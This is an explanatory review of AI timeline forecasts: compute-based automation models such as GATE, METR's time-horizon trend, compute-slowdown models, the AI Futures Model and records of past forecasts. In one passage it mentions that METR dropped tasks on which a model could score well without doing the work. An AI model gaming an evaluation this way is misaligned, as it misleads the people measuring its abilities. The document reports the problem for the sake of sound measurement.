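R = (C_task / C_train)^m · 10^(15 + 9i)

where C_task is the training compute at which the task becomes cheapest to run. The first factor never falls below 1. The number i is the task's place in the order of automation, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, so the minimum runs from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year to 10²⁴, somewhat above an estimate of the human brain's own computation.

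In the example, the task at the 55% mark needs 10³² FLOP of training. With a training run of that size, a digital worker uses about 10²⁰ FLOP a year, and chips that can supply this cost about $100 at GATE's starting prices. With a training run of 10³¹ FLOP, the developer needs 100 times as much inference, and the chips cost $10,000. With a run of 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP, the smallest that can do the task at all, they cost about $10 million. AI can therefore do the task more than two years before the training run reaches 10³² FLOP, but at a price few employers would pay. The planner has to weigh using compute for a larger training run, which makes all later digital workers on hard tasks cheaper, against using it to run more workers now.

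The tasks that AI can't yet do also limit the benefit. GATE combines tasks with the constant-elasticity formula, using an elasticity of about 0.6. If AI supplies unlimited labour for 55% of tasks and everyone who did them can move to the other 45%, total effective labour rises at most 7.6-fold compared with an economy in which people do everything. If nobody can move, it rises at most 3.4-fold. With the capital stock unchanged, output rises at most 3.7-fold in the first case and 2.2-fold in the second. GATE uses the product rule for the components of AI, but something closer to the weakest-link rule for the tasks in the economy.

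### Assumptions behind the single scale

All these models use the product rule to reduce the components to one number. *GATE* acknowledges that this hides the difference between reducing the compute needed for existing abilities and creating new ones. Distillation, for example, mostly does the first. The single number also leaves out gains that depend on scale, such as the Transformer's.

The product rule can also fail because of physical limits. GATE's paper cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP, however many chips a developer buys. Under GATE's defaults, full automation needs a training run within that range, at 10³⁰ physical FLOP, even when inference is used to the full and software reaches its ceiling of 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency.

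GATE leaves out the supply of data, and its paper warns that this could make the timelines too optimistic. Better data enters the model as part of software efficiency, but only as a multiplier. The model therefore can't represent tasks, such as delicate physical work, for which nobody has collected enough examples and more compute might not help at all. In the weakest-link example, a model like GATE would forecast 2.8 years instead of four, because it would leave out the wait for specialist data.

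The assumption that tasks fall in a single order is harder to defend. It means that AI with enough effective compute for one task can also do every task below it. Real systems write difficult software but struggle with physical jobs that most people find easy, and Bara's model needed separate thresholds for mental and physical work, seven orders of magnitude apart. GATE also assumes a fixed list of tasks, so no new kinds of work appear for people to do. Because GATE doesn't identify where particular tasks fall in the order, a company can't use a model of this kind to find out when AI will be able to process its invoices.

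The models also include few obstacles between AI being able to do a task and actually doing it. Davidson counted a task as automatable if organisations that made it a priority could profitably adapt to the AI within a year. This definition covers cost and some of the work of integration. In GATE, the planner uses AI wherever the economic benefit justifies the compute, so the model accounts for cost but has no auditors, licences or liability rules. The paper suggests that later versions might include regulations that protect certain occupations, such as judges. GATE also allows AI to replace people at every task without robots.

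With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI itself calls this unrealistic. The planner invests this much because it knows from the start that full automation will come. An optional setting makes investors uncertain how many tasks AI will ever be able to do, which lowers investment and slows automation.

### The case for a common scale

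Epoch AI defends such a simple model mainly on the grounds that anyone can see and change its assumptions, which should make debate about AI's economic effects more transparent. It describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, separate from its own views, and trusts the general patterns more than the numbers. It also says that few factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software, and that the automation formula could be replaced with any other without changing the rest of the model.

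A common scale makes disagreements easier to locate. At GATE's defaults, with full use of inference, the largest training run of early 2025 has to grow by 8.3 orders of magnitude to reach full automation. That takes 7.7 years if growth is twelvefold a year and 13.8 years if it is fourfold. Lowering the threshold from 10³⁶·⁵ to 10³³ FLOP brings full automation only 3.2 years sooner at the faster rate. In this example, the choice of growth rate matters more than the choice of threshold, because it changes the date by 6.1 years.

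The scale would be more useful if forecasters could test the formula as they went along. In the worked example, each tenfold rise in effective compute adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks that AI can do. If each rise added only five points, the gap to full automation would be 18 orders of magnitude instead of six. But nobody measures that share directly. GATE's starting value of 10% is partly inferred from the world's spending on compute, using the same production formula that the model uses to predict the effects of automation.

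## Forecasts that extend a measured capability trend

Other forecasters start from the trend in METR's time-horizon estimates, which cover models going back to 2019. They extend it to the level they think a milestone requires, and use compute, labour and algorithms to estimate when the trend will speed up or slow down.

### The time-horizon series

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They measured this on 170 tasks from RE-Bench (a set of machine-learning research problems), HCAST (a larger collection of software tasks), and a group of 66 new short tasks.

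METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and called the result Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could score well without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. METR had added far longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

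| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The choice of tasks accounts for some of the change. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the January tasks. The January tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

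METR's January tasks soon became too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model failed too few tasks for METR to estimate the upper end precisely. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

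Calculating a trend from figures for different task sets can therefore be misleading. The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November would suggest a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. METR's method treats the average time of the people who completed a task as its exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and for failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast by about four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the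 harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* finds the same pattern on unusual machine-learning problems, with an estimated doubling time of 4.8 months. But it estimates a horizon of 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about three times METR's figure, and 24 minutes for GPT-4, compared with METR's figure of less than four minutes.

The recent speed-up may be larger than the doubling times suggest. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in early 2025 was about an hour. Much of that growth was between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Later models' horizons have kept growing quickly on longer tasks, where each doubling is harder to achieve.

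The measured trend may also be narrower than it looks. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new judgement tasks. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

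### Why horizon growth might follow compute growth

A straight extrapolation assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen if AI companies could not keep increasing their compute so fast. Their model has two equations. In the first, the horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

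Y = F(A · C)

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. F can be any smooth function. In the second, better algorithms come from experiments:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

E is the compute a company uses for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments, and β measures how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

If experiments grow quickly, E^λ pulls ahead of A^β and algorithms improve faster. Then A^β catches up. Within months the two grow at the same rate, and from then on

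growth rate of A = (λ/β) · growth rate of E

Now let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon's growth rate is ε times the combined growth rate of A and C. If a company splits its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the rate g of its total research compute, so

growth rate of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g

The horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2018 or 2019, so ε must have stayed constant, which makes F a power law over that period. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

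Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, if compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve 3.7-fold and effective compute grows 15-fold. The horizon then grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months, as in the original series. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes nearly 14 months to double.

This result assumes that neither human nor AI researchers can make up for missing compute. The paper also considers a version in which staff contribute to algorithmic progress and their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A large rise in AI labour would change the result much more.

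### A test on Llama and Qwen

If the power law holds, a plot of the horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line for models built with the same algorithms, with the same slope for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

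Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted one slope to all 30 data points. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, perhaps because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text and the largest could have used more. They therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss with a better balance of data and model size. This raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

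The line holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the data cover only two model families, and the slope seems to flatten slightly at the top of that range. The comparison also doesn't test the second equation, because comparing models that use the same algorithms can't show whether experiments or researchers produce better algorithms.

The fitted slope also gives an estimate of software progress. Whitfill and colleagues divided the horizon's growth rate by ε to get the growth rate of effective compute, then subtracted the growth rate of training compute. Their result is about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. Unlike most of the earlier statistics, this estimate includes post-training.

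### The delay from a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, reported by the news site The Information. In these projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under this forecast, AI would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the trend.

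Stricter reliability lengthens the delay because more of the growth has to take place after the slowdown. If the trend would reach a milestone at time t, the slowdown begins at time s, and growth falls by a factor of r, then

delay = (t − s) · (r − 1)

Suppose the time horizon's growth rate halves three years from now, and that without this slowdown AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in three and a half years. The slowdown would delay that milestone by six months. Reaching 80% reliability on one-month tasks would take two more doublings if the 80% horizon stays at about a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a seven-month doubling time, those doublings would take 14 months without the slowdown, and the slowdown would delay the 80% milestone by 20 months. Milestones reached before the slowdown would not be delayed.

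The delays are longer if larger models gain less from extra compute. In a version of the forecast that assumes this, the slowdown delays 50% success on one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

Horizons have grown much faster since Whitfill and colleagues published their forecast. Growing from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon around September 2027. It would reach that horizon at 80% reliability by spring 2028 if the 80% horizon is still two doublings shorter. Both dates fall before or around the start of the projected slowdown, so the slowdown would cause little or no delay.

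The faster growth also casts doubt on the proportional rule. Under that rule, the doubling time would fall from 7 months to 3.6 only if compute growth rose from fourfold to nearly 15-fold a year, but *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) assumes that compute growth has not accelerated. Reinforcement learning may have raised the return on each unit of compute. Developers could also increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the total. They can't do that once it is most of the total, so growth could then return to the slower rate. AI may also have started doing enough of the research to speed up progress, which the basic model rules out.

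### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, built a model in which AI speeds up research. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The first version, from December 2025, set the requirement for this milestone in three steps:

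1. Choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
2. Estimate how much effective compute it currently takes to double the horizon.
3. Multiply by the number of doublings still to come.

Forecasts that extend a capability trend start with a judgement about what level of capability is required. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. He also lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

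Suppose that the 80% horizon is now two hours and the requirement is 2,000 hours, about one working year. Reaching it takes ten doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows 12-fold a year, each doubling requires 0.36 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute, and ten require 3.6. At that rate, the milestone is 3.3 years away. If slower progress in the components reduced effective compute growth to sixfold a year, the milestone would be 4.6 years away.

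The forecast also depends on whether later doublings get easier. If AI eventually does tasks of every length better than people, its horizon has to become infinite at some finite level of effective compute, so the doublings must get easier. In the example, if each doubling takes 10% less effective compute than the last, ten doublings take 2.3 orders of magnitude instead of 3.6, and the horizon becomes infinite at 3.6. A steady trend would give a horizon of only a year at that point, but the data so far can't easily distinguish a steady trend from one that is speeding up slightly.

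### How labour and compute feed back

The model then simulates the research that raises effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. How fast software efficiency improves depends on the human and AI coders who implement experiments, the compute available to run them, and what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Greater effective compute makes the next AI better at both coding and research taste.

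Better coding has a limited effect in this loop because experiments still take compute. In the version of their theory that includes staff, Whitfill and colleagues use a product rule that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third. Doubling labour alone then raises research input by 59%, and a tenfold increase in labour raises it 4.7-fold. Under a strict weakest-link rule with compute as the bottleneck, neither increase would help. Better research taste partly offsets the compute shortage by getting more out of each experiment.

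Once AI does all the research, further acceleration depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median settings in the first version of the model, improvements in taste alone were not enough, and each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before. But the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

### Targets from uplift and revenue

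Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to set the target.

The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An AI that makes no difference has an uplift of 1, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

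The target affects the wait less than the starting point does. The table gives the wait in months, assuming a five-month doubling time. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the figure from METR's second trial of coding tools, as something like a lower bound for present uplift. The full model's median for the target is 32.

| Present uplift | Target of 20 | Target of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 25 |
| 1.2 | 33 | 36 |
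| 1.04 | 44 | 48 |

Evidence for the doubling time is weak. Surveys of Anthropic's employees put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, which implies that the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo raised this to 3.5 months because the company's newest model was above its long-term trend, then chose five months out of deference to other researchers. If employees exaggerated the excess by a constant factor, the doubling time would not change, but exaggeration that grew with their enthusiasm for the tools would make the estimate too short.

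METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that could replace some of this self-reporting. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Since everyone had an AI, the design avoids the problem of developers refusing to work without one. But it measures the gain from one model to the next, so METR would still need a baseline to calculate total uplift, and a single task can't represent all of AI research.

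The other new target is revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. Lifland and colleagues extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company with an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to count and comes from actual use, but it also depends on profit margins and how much compute a company reserves for customers.

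Each forecaster combines the three resulting forecasts, giving the most weight to uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same person guessed the inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that fitted their existing views.

The August version also accounts for the time it takes to train a new model. Earlier versions let a better algorithm take effect immediately, which made very fast acceleration too likely.

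### Checking the feedback at Anthropic

METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic was the first serious test of the model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

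METR guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into AI speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. If research input follows the two-thirds rule and progress is proportional to input, researchers would have to be 2.2 times as productive to achieve that speed-up.

In even the most aggressive August forecast, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched it, the forecast date for automating AI research became much earlier. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the speed-up was growing more slowly than in most of the simulations that matched November alone. With so few simulations left, the new forecast depends on settings that had seemed unlikely in August. They have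 not established which of their assumptions was wrong.

Davidson concludes more narrowly that if progress doubled its pace when labour grew faster but compute didn't, compute can't have been a strict bottleneck. This counts against the basic version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which extra labour has no effect. But compute could become a bottleneck later, when AI supplies far more labour. Progress could also slow if many algorithmic gains depend on ever larger training runs. Davidson therefore found METR's report strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

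### Data as a hidden proportion

None of these models includes data as a separate input. Whitfill and colleagues include it in the efficiency term A, and the AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. This is a strong assumption because, in Patel and Han's experiments, six years of better data saved about three times as much compute as six years of better model recipes.

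Lifland roughly adjusts the model's forecast to account for data, which could be more or less of a bottleneck than the model assumes. Lifland guesses that including data would delay the Automated Coder a little, at least if machine-generated data proves hard to rely on.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data will slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. This is closer to Lifland's position than it sounds, because the two mostly concern different periods. Lifland's correction covers the automation of AI research, and Forethought agrees that data could significantly delay that stage. AI systems have plenty of computer code to learn from but little data that demonstrates good research taste. If reinforcement learning on some tasks continues to improve performance on others only slightly, developers may have to build training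 data for most parts of a researcher's job.

Forethought's main claim concerns what would happen next if AI could do the research and improve its own software without much extra compute. The quantity of data seems unlikely to be a constraint then, because software progress means getting the same capability from less data, and researchers can use the same dataset for many experiments. Forethought takes two other problems more seriously.

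Developers now improve the quality of their training data by filtering human writing, paying experts for demonstrations and turning existing software into exercises. Once AI is better than the best experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist, which takes time and compute. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

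Current models learned about the Transformer from a vast number of articles, tutorials and programs. A technique that AI invents has no such literature, and current models need many examples to master something new. An AI that matches human researchers on today's methods could therefore fall behind them on its own inventions until it can learn from fewer examples or writes enough training material about each one.

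Forethought argues that such handicaps slow every step by about the same proportion. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% slowdown makes them take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If the three improvements instead took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole process, but there are no measurements from beyond the human level to test this.

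AI would then have to learn the rest of the economy's work. Forethought relies on the difference between a trained network and a learning method. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, to train networks for both games, and the Transformer, first used for text, also works for images and sound. If AI researchers find a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, 1,000 workers in each occupation could supply more than 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months.

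Firms may not agree to let AI companies train on their data. Many regard it as their main advantage over competitors, and AI companies currently win business customers by promising not to train on it. Forethought expects AI companies to pay very high prices for the data, or to train a separate system for each firm that no competitor can use, and guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year. It acknowledges that distrust, employees' resistance and the law could delay some of these deals. The supply of this data depends on contracts and consent, so it need not grow in proportion to anything in the models.

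## How component-based forecasts and expert judgement have fared

A forecaster can predict component trends correctly but misjudge what they will lead to, so the component trend, the capability date and the deployment date need to be scored separately. A few years of records are enough to score a component trend. Most of the predicted capability dates are still in the future, and few forecasters gave a deployment date.

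### Component trends

In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. He was roughly right about the hardware. By 2004 Virginia Tech's cluster had exceeded the speed he had thought necessary in the mid-1980s, though it cost millions of dollars. But human-level AI had not arrived by 2010, and in 1999 Moravec had already moved the date to 2040.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checks Cotra's biological anchors in more detail. It compares the assumptions that Cotra and Davidson made with later figures from Epoch AI, which John Crox had collected for a review of Davidson's model. Their assumptions about spending and the price of compute were close. However, they left out the growing length of training runs, and they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

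Over five years, the difference between the expected and actual growth rates multiplies effective compute by about 230. Software accounts for roughly three-quarters of the forecast error on a logarithmic scale. In 2020, a threshold 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training run would have been 20 years away at the expected rate and 11 years away at the actual rate.

Cotra deliberately assumed slower algorithmic progress than OpenAI had measured for image classifiers, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative model that nobody has trained. This adjustment made the error worse but did not cause most of it. OpenAI had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's score halved every 16 months, which is still only 1.7-fold progress a year. That measurement made software progress look slow because AlexNet's score was an easy target by then. Cotra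 had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component of her forecast.

The model also assigned less than a 10% chance to the early dates that many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised it for using a single rate of algorithmic progress and a single rate of decline in compute prices. Using a range for each would have given early dates more weight.

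### Capability dates

The table lists the main revisions. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A superhuman coder is a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder.

| Forecast | Made | Milestone | Original date | Revised date | Main reason for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI | 2010 | 2040 (in 1999) | Higher estimate of the compute needed |
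| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 | 2040 (in 2022) | Faster growth in compute and software |
| Davidson's model | 2023 | AI able to do all economic tasks | About 2040 | About 2030 (Crox, 2025) | Faster component growth, and more automation already possible |
| *AI 2027* model | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027–2028 | About 2032 (December 2025) | Mostly changes to the model's structure |
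| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | New time-horizon data and a lower requirement |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 (April 2026) | New time-horizon data |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Slightly earlier (August 2026) | New targets based on coding uplift and revenue |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | 2027 (November 2026) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

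Moravec's 2010 is the only one of the original dates that has passed, and it was wrong. Cotra has revised her forecast again since 2022. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, she expected AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s, although this is a different milestone from the one in the table.

Forecasters have revised their timelines both earlier and later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimated probability of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast.

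### New data and changed models

A forecast date can move because the world has changed or because the forecaster has rebuilt the model. Crox's update to Davidson's model shows how much each input moved the date. Faster growth in compute and software, based on measurements, moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also assumed that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a judgement based on little data. This assumption cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. Together, the two changes moved it to late 2028. Crox's scenarios range from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

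The *AI 2027* revision of December 2025 was mostly structural. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved back by five years, from January 2027 to December 2031:

- About two years came from reducing the effect of early AI automation. The old model ignored the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and it contained an error that made AI's contribution rise too quickly.
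- About one year came from adding the compute that researchers need for experiments.
- About one year came from projecting slower growth in compute and staff.
- About one year came from new settings, and some seven months of this reflected slower growth in the 80% time horizon than the old model had predicted.

The April revision relied much more on new evidence. Besides METR's results, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited the popularity of coding agents. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In August Lifland and colleagues revised the structure again, but their forecast dates hardly changed.

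In November new evidence contradicted the August model. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 at the central estimate but only about 1.1 at the bottom of the wider range, a figure consistent with the August model.

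Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers extra compute for experiments a likely cause of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but a company can run more experiments without training larger models. If Tadepalli is right, part of the acceleration came from one component, the compute that the company bought for experiments, and that part will last only as long as this compute keeps growing.

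### Problems with scoring

Even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, as *AI 2027* forecast, the correct date would not show that the original reasoning was sound. The model published with that scenario produced an early date partly because of mistakes that its authors later corrected, and the correction moved the forecast away from 2027.

It is also unclear which date to score. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AIs doing AI research greatly accelerate progress, moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year. Other members had later medians. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, Lifland added that moving the events by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting.

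The conditions attached to a forecast can change too. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow development and a forecast date passes without the predicted result, the project can reasonably say that the condition was not met.

A scenario can be scored before its final date by comparing its predicted pace with actual progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this to 75% after more data arrived. The figure depends on the weighting, with averages over categories of prediction ranging from 58% to 66% and the median individual prediction at 84%.

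The figures behind the February average also varied widely. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later exceeded it, but AI's contribution to the speed of research was at only 17% of the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded from METR's report that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change in nine months suggests that at least one of the two estimates was poor, even if progress was fast.

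### Deployment dates

The clearest deployment forecasts came from companies, but Tesla's missed robotaxi dates are a reason to treat such forecasts with caution. Revenue forecasts have had mixed results. *AI 2027* predicted too little revenue for the leading AI companies, but OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $20 billion below earlier projections, according to an October item in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Revenue combines thousands of uses, so a correct forecast would not show that the forecaster knew which jobs AI could do well enough.

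The same page lists a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people could not review the code quickly enough.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times too long in both cases.

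A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. If the gap stayed constant, a forecaster could add 18 months to each benchmark date. But Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay was increasing.

### Expert surveys and crowd forecasts

Surveys ask experts for a date without requiring a model of the components. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the main results in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. Language models wrote most of the text, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts.

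| Forecasters | Year asked | Milestone | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 38 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | 24 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Full automation of labour | 2164 | 142 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 93 |
| Metaculus users | 2020 | AGI, by the site's criteria | About 2070 | 50 |
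| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's criteria | About 2033 | 7 |

The 69-year gap between the two milestones in the 2023 survey is hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues attribute it in one place to deployment, which full automation would require, and in another to the wording of the question. If wording explains much of the gap, we can't use the survey to estimate how long experts expect deployment to take.

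Critics often say that expert forecasts always put AGI 15 to 25 years away. Sarma and colleagues note that the evidence for this comes from a limited dataset, and the Metaculus forecasts don't fit the pattern, because the expected wait for AGI fell by 43 years in about six years. However, Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than most definitions of AGI.

Surveyed experts also have trouble judging nearer events. *Through a glass darkly* (Alexander, 2023) observes that a 2016 expert survey at first seemed accurate, but that experts in its 2022 repeat often misjudged milestones AI had already reached.

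In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a more definite milestone, whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at 30%. OpenAI's models solved one in September 2026. The more confident group's forecasts were closer to the outcome, but one question is too few to judge forecasting skill, and an expert who gave 81% may still have expected a solution to take another decade.

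### Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster behind the experiments on data and recipes, changed position quickly. In 2025 Patel told the Limitless Podcast that AGI had a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. Early in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. That November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

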